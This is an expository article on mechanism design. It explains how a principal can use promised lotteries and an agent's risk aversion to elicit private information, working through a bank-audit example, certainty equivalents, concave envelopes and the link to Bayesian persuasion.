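# Using an Agent's Risk Aversion to Elicit Private Information

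## Lotteries, risk aversion and private information

Decision makers often get their facts from someone who would prefer a different decision. For example, a head office needs its divisions to report how much money they can use well, but every division would like more. Economists call what the better-informed side knows its private information, and much of game theory deals with rules that make it worthwhile to reveal such information. Many of these rules use prices or other payments, but a less familiar kind uses risk. The decision maker promises to answer certain reports with a gamble, and the other side's dislike of gambling takes the place of a price.

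*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) gives a small example. An auditor must score a bank between 0 and 1. The bank's standards are either high or low, and only the bank knows which. The auditor's payoff is the score if the standards are high and one minus the score if they are low. The bank wants the highest possible score, whatever its standards.

Suppose the auditor puts the chance of high standards at 40%. With no other information, a score of *a* earns her 0.4*a* + 0.6(1 − *a*) = 0.6 − 0.2*a* on average. Her best choice is to give every bank a zero, which earns her 0.6 on average. If she knew each bank's standards, she would always earn 1. Asking the bank does not help. If answering "high" led to a better score than answering "low", a bank with low standards would also answer "high", and the auditor would learn nothing. With fixed scores, banks have no reason to lie only if both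 answers lead to the same score, and then the auditor cannot use the answer.

### The parties and the promise

The auditor is the principal, the party who chooses the action (here the score) or the rule that sets it. The bank is the agent, who has private information and is affected by the action. That information is called the state, or his type. He sends a report, which does not directly affect his payoff and which she cannot check. The auditor's expected payoff is 0.6 if she relies on her prior beliefs alone (her no-communication payoff) and 1 if she knows the state (the first-best).

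She can answer a report with a fixed action or with a lottery, which is a probability distribution over actions. "Score 1 with probability one half, otherwise score 0" is a lottery. Levin (2006), in *Choice under Uncertainty*, writes a lottery over n outcomes as a list of n nonnegative probabilities that add up to 1. A sure outcome is a lottery in which one probability is 1. Tossing a coin to decide which of two lotteries to run gives another lottery, whose probabilities can be found by multiplying out those of the coin and the two lotteries.

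A mechanism is a rule that fixes in advance what follows each report. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages and a preset rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. A mechanism is deterministic if it assigns a single action to each report, and stochastic if it assigns a lottery to at least some reports.

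A mechanism is incentive compatible if no type gains by misreporting. The Academy shows how easily a sensible rule can fail this test. Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, and each privately knows what it is worth to them. Both report a value, and if Peter's is higher, he buys the piano at the price halfway between the two. If both reported honestly, the piano would be sold exactly when Peter values it more than Erika does. But Erika gains by overstating her value a little, because she gets a higher price in every sale that still goes through and loses only sales that would have earned her almost nothing. Peter similarly gains by understating his value, and as a result some worthwhile sales never happen.

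Because of the revelation principle, a principal need not search through every possible mechanism. Anything she can achieve with an elaborate game she can also achieve with an incentive compatible mechanism that asks the agent for the truth, because she can build into its rules whatever he would have done in the game. The principle has a limit that matters a good deal for lotteries. It guarantees one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing, in which the agent is truthful, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the same mechanism may have other equilibria with worse outcomes.

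The principal must also be able to commit to her announced rule. Suppose the auditor has promised a coin toss between 1 and 0 to any bank that reports high standards, and a bank truthfully does so. She now knows that the right score is 1, so the toss can only hurt her. But if banks expect her to skip the toss and award the 1, those with low standards will report high standards too. Under full commitment, she must follow the announced rule, including any lotteries, whatever she later learns. Iakovlev describes this as the standard assumption in mechanism design.

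Under partial commitment the rule binds only with a known probability below one, which he writes as χ, and otherwise the principal does what she then thinks best. An agent who is weighing up a report has to average over the two possibilities:

χ × (expected utility of the promised lottery) + (1 − χ) × (expected utility of what she would freely choose).

One can picture χ as the share of cases that an automatic rule settles, with a human official deciding the rest.

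The terms "principal" and "agent" are clearer here than "sender" and "receiver", which writers on persuasion use. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor sends information to a judge, who acts on it, so the receiver is whoever acts on a message. By that convention the auditor is a receiver, and Iakovlev sometimes uses the word for his principal. But the bank receives the random score, and the scheme works because of the bank's attitude to risk, so "receiver" could also describe the bank. The two settings also differ in who makes a commitment. The prosecutor, as sender, commits to an investigation and to reporting its result honestly, whereas the auditor, who hears the message, commits to a response.

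### What a lottery is worth to someone who dislikes risk

Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of these utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to be possible. He must rank all lotteries consistently, and his ranking must not jump when probabilities change slightly. His preferences must also satisfy independence, which means that if he prefers lottery p to lottery q, he still prefers the mixture containing p when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Levin identifies independence as the more controversial requirement, and much of the evidence against the theory concerns it. Adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no choice, so we can set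 the worst score's utility at 0 and the best score's at 1.

Let the bank's utility from a score of a be √a, as in Iakovlev's example. Offer it a 50% chance of 1 and a 50% chance of 0. Its expected utility is

0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5.

A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure outcome that the agent values exactly as much as the lottery. Here it is the score c for which √c = 0.5, so c = 0.25. The lottery's average score is 0.5, so this bank would give up half of the average to avoid the risk. More generally, a lottery that scores 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has an average of q and a certainty equivalent of q². These are 0.8 and 0.64 when q = 0.8, and 0.2 and 0.04 when q = 0.2.

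An agent is risk-averse if he always prefers the average of a lottery for certain to the lottery itself. In symbols, with E for an average,

E[u(x)] ≤ u(E[x]) for every lottery.

This is Jensen's inequality, and it holds for every lottery exactly when u is concave. A concave curve bends downward, so a straight line joining two of its points never rises above it. The expected utility of a gamble between two scores lies on that line, so it is at most the utility of the average score. The square root curve is concave because each additional point of score adds less utility than the one before. An agent whose utility is a straight line is risk-neutral and cares only about the average score, while one whose utility curves upward prefers risk.

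To compare two people one needs a measure of how sharply their utility curves bend. The second derivative u″ will not do on its own, since doubling every utility doubles u″ and changes nobody's behaviour. Dividing by the slope removes the problem, and the result is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion:

A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x).

The economist Miles Kimball traces the link between risk aversion and concave utility to Bernoulli in 1738, and the recognition of concavity as a measure of risk aversion to John Pratt in 1964 and Kenneth Arrow in 1965.

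| Utility from a score of a | Certainty equivalent of a 50–50 chance of 1 or 0 | Arrow–Pratt coefficient at a |
|---|---|---|
| a² (seeks risk) | 0.71 | −1/a |
| a (risk-neutral) | 0.50 | 0 |
| √a | 0.25 | 1/(2a) |
| fourth root of a | 0.06 | 3/(4a) |

The two right-hand columns rank the four agents in the same order, and a theorem of Pratt's explains why. In Levin's statement of the theorem, three conditions on two agents with utilities u and v are equivalent: u's certainty equivalent is at most v's for every lottery; u's Arrow–Pratt coefficient is at least v's at every outcome; and u = g(v) for some increasing, concave g. In the table, for example, the fourth root is the square root of the square root, so g is the square root.

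The proof is short. If u = g(v), then u has the lower certainty equivalent for every lottery exactly when E[g(v)] ≤ g(E[v]) always holds, and that is Jensen's inequality applied to g. Differentiating u = g(v) twice gives

A(x, u) = A(x, v) − v′(x) × g″(v(x)) / g′(v(x)),

and the last term, with its minus sign, adds to u's coefficient whenever g bends downward. The comparison asks a lot. It has to hold at every outcome, and two people whose coefficients cross, one being more cautious about small amounts and the other about large ones, cannot be ranked at all.

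An agent's risk aversion can also vary with how much he already has. For square-root utility, the coefficient 1/(2a) falls as the score rises. If the bank faced an even chance of gaining or losing 0.05, it would give up about 0.0067 to avoid the gamble when starting from a score of 0.1, but only about 0.0007 when starting from 0.9. Wolitzky, in *Attitudes toward Risk*, treats this pattern, called decreasing absolute risk aversion, as the natural assumption about wealth, since richer people are usually more willing to accept a given gamble. Pratt (1992), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, first published in 1964, also considered risks as a proportion of total assets, for which the matching coefficient is relative risk aversion, x × A(x). This coefficient is a constant one half for square-root utility. Theorists often use utilities with constant relative risk aversion because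 they are easy to work with.

### What mixing can achieve

While risk aversion concerns the agent, the concave envelope shows what the principal can gain from randomising. If she randomises between two points on a payoff curve, she can reach on average any point on the straight line between them. This does better than a fixed choice where the curve lies below the line, and worse where it lies above. The concave envelope gives the highest average payoff she can reach, with or without randomising. It is the smallest concave function that lies on or above the curve, like a string pulled tight over the top. Kamenica and Gentzkow call it the concave closure, and an older name for it is the concavification.

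The curve x² is convex between 0 and 1, so its envelope is the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At x = 0.5, the curve is at 0.25 and the envelope is at 0.5. The curve 1 − x² is concave on the same interval, so it is its own envelope and mixing gains nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow use a step function that is 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 from there on. Its envelope rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then stays flat. At x = 0.3, the function is 0 and the envelope is 0.6.

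The horizontal axis depends on the problem. For Kamenica and Gentzkow, it is the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty. For the auditor, it is the utility she gives the bank, and her payoff in a given state, written as a function of that utility, is the mutual payoff function. Suppose the bank's standards are high and she wants to give it a utility of 0.5. With a fixed score, she must choose 0.25 and earns 0.25. With the coin toss between 1 and 0, the bank gets the same utility and she earns 0.5 on average. Her mutual payoff function is therefore the convex curve u², and lotteries raise her payoff to its envelope, u. The auditor's best rule exploits the difference between the two.

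### Three kinds of disagreement

What lotteries can elicit depends on whether and how the agent's preferences change with what he knows. In the audit, both kinds of bank want a higher score and have square-root utility, so they rank every pair of lotteries the same way. Because these preferences are state-independent, the auditor cannot design an option that appeals only to banks with high standards. She can at most make her options equally attractive and assume that an indifferent bank will tell the truth, which is a strong assumption because the bank has no incentive to do so.

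The principal's problem is easier if types differ in their tolerance for risk. In *Solomonic separation*, Miller, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2013) study a principal who allocates budgets and wants the larger ones to go to the most productive agents. She offers each agent a choice between a sure budget and a risky one. If the more productive agents are also less risk-averse, they choose the risky budget and the others choose the sure one, each strictly preferring his choice. The scheme depends on this link between productivity and risk tolerance, which may not hold in practice.

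An agent's ideal action can also depend on the state. For example, a manager may know how large a project should be but want it somewhat larger than head office does. Their interests then partly align, since both want a bigger project when the facts call for one and neither wants a very small or very large one. Lotteries have a different use here: the principal can make some answers riskier than others, and so less attractive to a risk-averse agent, without using payments. How much she gains is less clear than in the audit. *Stochastic Mechanisms In Settings Without Monetary Transfers* (2006) gives an example in which lotteries bring the principal arbitrarily close to the first-best. It also proves that, with quadratic payoffs and a regularity condition on the agent's information and bias, she does best with a rule that uses no lotteries.

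## How a promised lottery makes an agent reveal what he knows

The auditor earns 0.6 by giving every bank a zero, and she cannot earn more with fixed scores. With the right lottery, she earns 2/3. Iakovlev derives the auditor's rule from a general formula for agents with state-independent preferences. The formula gives the most a principal can earn under any rule, provided she can fully commit to her rule and an agent with nothing to gain from lying tells the truth.

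Such preferences are common among people who give advice. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, mention salespeople who want to sell higher-commission products, politicians who want to get elected and lawyers who want favourable rulings.

### Every report must be worth the same

By the revelation principle, the auditor can ask each bank for its type and look for a rule under which no bank gains by lying. Let U(high) and U(low) be a bank's expected utilities from reporting high and low standards. A bank with high standards tells the truth only if U(high) ≥ U(low), and a bank with low standards only if U(low) ≥ U(high). Both kinds of bank value any given lottery equally, so U(high) and U(low) are the same for both, and the two conditions can hold together only if U(high) = U(low). With more than two states, the argument applies to each pair of reports, so every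 report must give the agent the same expected utility, u.

With fixed scores, the report would then be useless, but lotteries leave the auditor more room. Here are three ways to give a bank with square-root utility an expected utility of 1/3:

| What the bank receives | Bank's expected utility | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A sure score of 1/9 | 1/3 | 0.11 |
| A 50–50 chance of 4/9 or 0 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
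| A one-in-three chance of 1, otherwise 0 | 1/3 | 0.33 |

The bank does not care which of these it gets. The auditor does, and her preference depends on the bank's standards.

The reports have to be equally attractive only before the lottery is drawn. A bank that reports high standards and then draws a zero will wish it had reported low standards, but it can no longer change its report. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2023) makes the same distinction for a mediator, such as an online platform that turns a seller's unverifiable reports into messages to buyers. If the platform commits to a random rule, the seller must expect the same payoff from every report, but his actual payoff can vary with the message the platform sends. Corrao and Dai express this condition as zero covariance between the seller's payoff and the buyers' resulting beliefs.

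In the audit, the corresponding condition is that a bank's utility is uncorrelated with its standards, though its score can still be correlated with them. Because the bank is risk-averse, the auditor can give banks with high standards a higher average score without giving them a higher expected utility.

### Deriving the best payoff

Let p_s be the prior probability of state s, u_A(a) the agent's utility from action a, and u_P(a, s) the principal's payoff from action a in state s. Iakovlev assumes that actions lie between 0 and 1, that both parties' utilities are continuous, and that the agent's utility rises strictly from 0 at the lowest action to 1 at the highest.

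The first step is to describe each action by the utility it gives the agent. Only one action gives him a utility of v, namely u_A⁻¹(v), so the principal's payoff in state s is

g_s(v) = u_P(u_A⁻¹(v), s).

This is the mutual payoff function. A lottery over actions is now a lottery over values of v, and the incentive condition requires the average value of v to equal u after every report.

For a fixed u, the principal can choose the lottery for each report separately, as long as each one has E[v] = u. In each state s, she therefore looks for the lottery that maximizes E[g_s(v)] under this constraint.

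The answer is the concave envelope of g_s at u, which we can write as G_s(u). To see that no lottery does better, recall that the envelope lies on or above the curve and is itself concave. Hence

E[g_s(v)] ≤ E[G_s(v)] ≤ G_s(E[v]) = G_s(u),

where the second inequality is Jensen's. To see that she can reach G_s(u), consider the point on the envelope directly above u. If it lies on the original curve, a single action is enough. Otherwise it lies on a straight segment between two points of the curve, and she mixes those two actions in the proportions that give an average of u. She therefore never needs a lottery with more than two outcomes.

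Finally, she weights the states by their prior probabilities and chooses the best u:

highest payoff = max over u from 0 to 1 of Σ_s p_s G_s(u).

A weighted sum of concave functions is also concave, so any local maximum she finds is the overall maximum. The formula also works if several actions give the agent the same utility. In that case, g_s(v) is her highest payoff from those actions in state s.

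### The audit in numbers

The auditor's mutual payoff function for high standards is v², with envelope u. For low standards it is 1 − v², which is its own envelope. With a 40% chance of high standards, she maximises

0.4u + 0.6(1 − u²).

The slope, 0.4 − 1.2u, is zero at u = 1/3. To reach the envelope for high standards, she mixes the two ends of the curve, which are scores of 0 and 1. Her rule is therefore:

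- If the bank reports high standards, it scores 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise.
- If it reports low standards, it scores 1/9 for certain.

The lottery gives a bank an expected utility of 1/3 × √1 + 2/3 × √0 = 1/3, and the sure score gives it √(1/9) = 1/3. If both kinds of bank tell the truth, the auditor earns

0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 8/9 = 0.667.

| | Average score, high standards | Average score, low standards | Auditor's payoff |
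|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Best rule with lotteries | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.667 |
| Full knowledge of standards | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |

The rule captures one sixth of what full knowledge would add. Most of the shortfall arises because banks with high standards score zero two times out of three, which lowers the auditor's payoff by 0.267 compared with the first-best. The undeserved 1/9 for banks with low standards lowers it by another 0.067.

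Communication also raises the expected utility of both kinds of bank from 0 to 1/3. But an agent does not always benefit. In another of Iakovlev's examples, a health insurer sets premiums for applicants of three risk types. The insurer does best by responding to the riskiest and safest types with lotteries, and an applicant's expected utility falls from about 0.67 to about 0.51.

How much the auditor gains depends on her prior. For a probability ρ of high standards below one half, Iakovlev obtains

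u = ρ / (2(1 − ρ)) and a payoff of 1 − ρ + ρ² / (4(1 − ρ)).

The same expressions hold until ρ reaches 2/3, where u reaches 1. Above that point the auditor gives every bank the top score and has no use for reports.

| Chance of high standards | Payoff without communication | Utility promised to the bank | Payoff from the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.056 | 0.903 |
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.125 | 0.813 |
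| 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.700 |

The gain is largest, at 0.125, when the two types are equally likely and a guess is most often wrong. It is tiny when high standards are rare, but it never disappears. With square-root utility, even a score of 0.0001 gives a bank a utility of 0.01, as much as a 1% chance of the top score. The auditor can therefore offer banks with high standards that 1% chance while giving the others an undeserved score of only 0.0001. Not all utility curves have this property.

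### Why high standards earn the lottery

It may seem odd to answer the better report with a gamble. The reason is that the auditor wants banks with high standards to have a high average score, and a lottery gives them a higher average than a sure score of equal value to them. For square-root utility, the difference has a simple form. A score is the square of the utility it gives, so

average score = E[v²] = u² + Var(v),

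where Var(v) is the variance of the bank's utility. At a given u, every bit of variance adds the same amount to the average score. Variance is greatest when the only possible scores are 0 and 1, and it then equals u(1 − u). With u = 1/3, that raises the average score from 1/9 to 1/3.

If a bank has low standards, the auditor wants the lowest average score that gives the bank a utility of u, so she should use a sure score. If she instead answered "low" with the lottery and "high" with the sure score, her payoff would be 0.4u² + 0.6(1 − u), which is below 0.6 for every u above zero.

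### Why randomising alone gains nothing

The lottery is useful only with a report. Without one, a lottery over scores gives the auditor the average of the individual scores' payoffs, which cannot exceed the best of them. Likewise, for any principal who maximises expected payoff and learns nothing, some fixed action is at least as good as any lottery.

Each half of the auditor's rule does worse than a zero when she applies it to every bank. She would earn 0.533 if every bank faced the one-in-three lottery and 0.578 if every bank got a sure 1/9. She earns 0.667 only because the lottery goes to banks with high standards and the sure score to the others.

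The difference comes from the order in which she averages and takes envelopes. Without a report, she averages her two payoff curves first, which gives 0.4v² + 0.6(1 − v²) = 0.6 − 0.2v². This average is concave, so it is its own envelope. Even if it had a convex stretch, taking the envelope would not raise its maximum. With a report, she takes the envelope of each curve first and then averages them, which gives 0.6 + 0.4u − 0.6u². For every u between 0 and 2/3, this is above 0.6, the most she can get without a report.

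### The likeness to Bayesian persuasion

The main step of the proof comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor who chooses an investigation to present to a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of innocent ones. After an incriminating result, the judge believes the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, and after the other result, she is certain the defendant is innocent. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

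The judge's possible beliefs, weighted by how often she holds them, average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction on the beliefs an investigation can produce. The prosecutor can therefore mix any points on his payoff curve that average to the prior, and his best payoff is the envelope's value at 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow credit Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler with very similar methods for repeated games in which one player has private information.

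The auditor's problem has the same structure, with the bank's utility in place of the judge's belief:

| Persuading the judge | Eliciting the bank's standards |
|---|---|
| The judge's belief after seeing a result | The bank's utility from the score it receives |
| An investigation, which spreads out her beliefs | A lottery, which spreads out its utilities |
| Beliefs must average to the prior | Utilities must average to u |
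| One payoff curve | One payoff curve for each state |
| The prior is given | The principal chooses u |

Iakovlev points out the two differences in the last rows. The auditor needs a set of lotteries, one for each report, that all give the bank the same expected utility. More importantly, she chooses that utility, and so the point on the axis where she reads her envelopes, whereas the prosecutor has to read his at 0.3, the probability of guilt. A poor choice lowers her payoff. For instance, a promise of u = 0.8 would earn her only 0.536. The prior affects her payoff only as the weight on each envelope.

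Both problems depend on commitment, but Lipnowski and Ravid study an adviser and a decision maker who cannot commit. The adviser's preferences do not depend on the state. In their example, a think tank values the second of two reforms at 2, the first at 1 and the status quo at 0. Only one reform is good for the lawmaker, each is equally likely to be that one, and she is willing to pass a reform only if she is at least 75% sure it is good. The think tank recommends the second reform whenever it is good and a third of the time when it is not. This leaves the lawmaker exactly 75% sure and therefore indifferent, so she is willing to toss a fair coin between that reform and the status quo. The think tank then expects 1 from either recommendation and has no reason to mislead her.

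The lawmaker doesn't need to promise a coin toss because either outcome suits her equally well. The auditor's entire gain, however, depends on commitment. Without it, she would give a bank a 1 if she thought it more likely than not to have high standards, and a 0 if she thought it less likely than not. Her beliefs after the different reports must average to 0.4, so at least one report would lead to a 0. Since all reports have to be worth the same to the bank, all of them would then lead to a 0, and she would be back at 0.6.

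### Why truth is never strictly better

Under the auditor's rule, a bank is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and no change to the rule can make it strictly prefer the truth.

Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, gives an argument that covers every possible response to the agent's messages, including random ones. An agent with state-independent preferences cares how often he sends each message, but not in which states he sends it. Truthful banks report high standards 40% of the time, so a bank that ignored its own standards and gave that answer at random 40% of the time would expect the same utility as a truthful one. Every informative way of reporting has an uninformative counterpart that is equally good for the agent, so no informative way can be strictly best unless his preferences change, for example by including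 a slight dislike of lying.

Ties are common in economic models and often harmless. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge is also indifferent when she convicts, and they assume that she does what the prosecutor would like. But the prosecutor can remove the tie with little loss. If he designs the investigation so that an incriminating result leaves her 51% sure of guilt, she strictly prefers to convict, and the conviction rate falls only from 60% to 58.8%. The auditor has no similar way to remove the tie, even by accepting a much larger loss.

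The agent's indifference has one advantage for the principal. Whitmeyer (2023), in *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver*, proves that when an agent with state-independent preferences becomes better informed, neither the principal's highest nor her lowest equilibrium payoff falls, whether or not she can commit to a random response. Since the agent is indifferent between the messages he uses, he is willing to blur his new information until it matches what he knew before, so his extra knowledge cannot take away anything she could already achieve. But his indifference also makes him just as willing to give answers that contain no information.

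The tie also depends on the auditor knowing the bank's utility exactly. Suppose the utility is a^0.49 instead of a^0.5. The lottery is still worth 1/3, or 0.333, because the utilities of scores of 0 and 1 do not change, but the sure score of 1/9 is now worth 0.341. Every bank therefore reports low standards, and the auditor earns 0.578. If the utility is a^0.51 instead, the sure score is worth 0.326, every bank reports high standards, and she earns 0.533. In both cases she would earn more by giving every bank a zero.

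## How the gain depends on the shape of the agent's utility

The square root is one of the utility functions a^k, and varying k shows how much of the auditor's gain comes from the bank's risk aversion. The bank is risk-averse if k is below 1, increasingly so as k falls, and risk-seeking if k is above 1. Its coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1 − k at every score, by a formula in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Attitudes Towards Risk*.

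### Banks that dislike risk

Take k below 1 and let ρ again be the probability of high standards. A utility of v now corresponds to a score of v^(1/k). The mutual payoff function for high standards is v^(1/k), which is convex and has the straight line v as its envelope. For low standards it is 1 − v^(1/k), which is concave and is its own envelope. The auditor therefore maximises

ρu + (1 − ρ)(1 − u^(1/k)).

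The slope is zero when

u = (kρ / (1 − ρ))^(k/(1 − k)).

Her rule has the same form as before, with a chance u of the top score after "high" and a sure score of u^(1/k) after "low". At the best u, the second term costs her exactly kρu, so for ρ below one half her gain over no communication is

(1 − k)ρu = (1 − k) ρ (kρ / (1 − ρ))^(k/(1 − k)).

When k = 1/2, this is ρ²/(4(1 − ρ)), as in the original audit. Knowing every bank's standards would add ρ to her payoff, so the rule captures a share (1 − k)u of that gain. The table shows the results when ρ = 0.4.

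| k | Certainty equivalent of a 50–50 chance of 1 or 0 | Chance of a 1 after "high" | Sure score after "low" | Auditor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.951 | 0.006 | 0.976 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.740 | 0.049 | 0.866 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.550 | 0.092 | 0.765 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 0.397 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.613 |
| 0.9 | 0.463 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 |

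Mild risk aversion adds very little to the auditor's gain here, which is only 0.0004 at k = 0.9. The gain is small because kρ/(1 − ρ), which is below 1, is raised to the power k/(1 − k), and this exponent is 9 at k = 0.9 and grows without limit as k approaches 1. The auditor gains more from the same bank if she starts out less sure of its standards. At even odds and k = 0.9, her gain is 0.019, nearly fifty times as large but still small compared with the 0.5 that full knowledge would add.

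At the other end of the table, the payoff approaches the first-best of 1. As k falls to 0, so does k × log k, which makes u tend to 1 and the gain tend to ρ. A bank with k = 0.01 cares about little except avoiding a score of zero. It values a sure score of 0.006 as much as a 95% chance of the top score, so the auditor can give nearly every bank what it deserves.

Sellers can exploit a buyer's fear of risk in a similar way. *Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer* (Chawla, Goldner and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller with one item and a buyer who undervalues anything uncertain. The seller offers lotteries alongside a sure sale, and the buyer's dislike of the lotteries lets her charge more for the sure sale. As his aversion grows, she can extract nearly all of his value. As in the audit, she never needs a lottery with more than two outcomes. Chawla and colleagues also prove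 that these gains are limited, because an ordinary fixed price earns at least a constant fraction of the best revenue unless the buyer gives almost no weight to any gain that isn't nearly certain. The top rows of the table assume a comparable aversion. At k = 0.1, the bank would give up an even chance of a perfect score for a sure 0.001.

The limit also depends on how bad the worst score is. As k falls to 0, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, 1 − k, rises only to 1, its value for logarithmic utility. That degree of risk aversion is not extreme for most gambles, but it becomes extreme when one outcome is zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the bank has logarithmic utility but the auditor cannot score it below 0.01, then with ρ = 0.4 she can earn at most 0.747, compared with 0.598 without communication and 0.994 with full knowledge. This is less than two fifths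 of the gain from full knowledge.

### How likely high standards can be

Above ρ = 1/2, an uninformed auditor gives every bank a 1 and earns ρ. The same u is still best as long as it is below 1, so her gain becomes

1 − 2ρ + (1 − k)ρu.

This falls to zero at ρ = 1/(1 + k), where u reaches 1. The cut-off is 0.91 for k = 0.1, 0.67 for the square root (k = 0.5) and 0.53 for k = 0.9.

To see where the cut-off comes from, suppose the auditor starts from the uninformed rule and lowers the score of banks that report low standards from 1 to 0.98. With square-root utility, these banks lose about 1% of their utility, so to keep them from claiming high standards, she must give banks that report high standards a 1% chance of a zero. She gains 0.02 on each low-standards bank and loses 0.01 on each high-standards one, which is worthwhile if fewer than two thirds of banks have high standards. For other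 values of k, cutting the sure score by ε requires a chance of about kε of a zero, so the change is worthwhile if 1 − ρ > kρ.

A similar test works at the bottom of the scale and for any strictly concave utility function u_A. If the auditor raises the sure score from 0 to a small ε, she loses (1 − ρ)ε on low-standards banks. She can then offer the others a chance u_A′(0) × ε of the top score, which earns her ρ × u_A′(0) × ε. Putting the two tests together, she gains from communication exactly when

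u_A′(1) < (1 − ρ)/ρ < u_A′(0).

The middle term is the odds against high standards. A strictly concave curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has a slope above 1 at 0 and below 1 at 1, so any such risk aversion produces a gain at even odds, though not necessarily at other odds. The functions a^k with k below 1 are infinitely steep at zero, which is why the auditor gained from them no matter how rare high standards were.

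The result is different under constant absolute risk aversion, where the bank's rescaled utility is (1 − e^(−ca))/(1 − e^(−c)) and c is its Arrow–Pratt coefficient. The slope at zero is finite. The auditor gains only if the probability of high standards lies between 0.39 and 0.63 when c = 1, or between 0.17 and 0.97 when c = 5. A bank with c = 1 would accept a sure score of 0.38 in place of an even chance of 1 or 0, so it is slightly more cautious about that gamble than a bank with k = 0.75. Yet at ρ = 0.3 the auditor gains nothing from the first bank and 0.0025 from the second. The gain there depends on how much the bank values a small increase in score from zero, which its attitude to a large gamble does not reliably show.

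### Banks that like risk

An agent who enjoys gambling serves the auditor equally well. Replace k by 1/k, so that the bank's utility is a^(1/k) with k still below 1. A utility of v now requires a sure score of v^k. The mutual payoff function for high standards, v^k, is concave, while the one for low standards, 1 − v^k, is convex and has 1 − v as its envelope. The auditor maximises

ρu^k + (1 − ρ)(1 − u),

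and the solution is u = (kρ/(1 − ρ))^(1/(1 − k)). At this u, the cost (1 − ρ)u equals kρu^k, so the gain for ρ below one half is

(1 − k)ρu^k = (1 − k) ρ (kρ / (1 − ρ))^(k/(1 − k)),

exactly as before.

The lottery has moved to the other report. When ρ = 0.4 and the bank's utility is a², the best rule is:

- If the bank reports high standards, it scores 1/3 for certain.
- If it reports low standards, it scores 1 with probability 1/9 and 0 otherwise.

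Both answers are worth 1/9 to the bank. The average scores are the same as with the square-root bank, so the auditor again earns 0.667. This time the gamble makes a low average score more attractive, because the bank likes risk.

The symmetry between a utility function and its inverse also holds for functions other than power functions. If a bank with utility f values a sure score of x as much as a chance y of the top score, then y = f(x). A bank whose utility is the inverse of f values a sure score of y as much as a chance x of the top score. With the second bank, the auditor can therefore swap the sure score and the lottery without changing either average. Her payoff depends only on the averages, so it stays the same.

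Nikolova, Pountourakis and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Mechanism Design with Risk-loving Agents*, find that the best way to use risk in a sale also depends on the buyers' attitude to it. In earlier work they describe, a seller facing risk-averse buyers does best to sell chances of getting the item at fixed prices, and the risk of not getting it deters buyers from bidding too low. With risk-loving buyers, the seller should randomise the price instead. In their example, a buyer's value for the item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A fixed price of 1/2 earns 1/4 on average. A price of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, has the same average but appeals more to a buyer who likes risk. If his utility from a net gain of x is e^x − 1, he accepts whenever his value is above 0.38, and average revenue rises to 0.31.

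Raising the stakes can increase that revenue further. Nikolova and colleagues cite Toomas Hinnosaar's result that a seller could extract unlimited revenue from some risk-loving buyers by charging a huge amount with a tiny probability, and they cap payments to rule this out. The auditor needs no such cap because scores cannot exceed 1, and already uses the widest gamble available. Unlike a random score, a random price can earn more even if every buyer faces the same one.

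### Curvature relative to the principal's

So far the auditor's payoff has been linear in the score. Now suppose it is a^q if standards are high and 1 − a^q if they are low, for some positive q. Her no-communication payoff is still the larger of ρ and 1 − ρ, and her first-best is still 1. The mutual payoff functions become v^(q/k) and 1 − v^(q/k), which are the earlier functions with k replaced by k/q. Every result above therefore holds with the same substitution.

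| Bank's exponent k | Auditor's exponent q | k/q | Report that earns the lottery | Auditor's payoff at ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | high | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | high | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | neither | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | low | 0.667 |

Risk aversion on the bank's side is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain. In the second row, the bank is risk-neutral. The auditor responds to a report of "high" with a one-in-three chance of the top score and to "low" with a sure score of 1/3, so the average score is the same whatever the bank reports. The auditor gains because her own payoff is convex in the score when standards are high and concave when they are low. Describing the original audit, Iakovlev makes the related point that a principal who gets no direct benefit from random actions has to rely mainly on the agent's attitude to risk.

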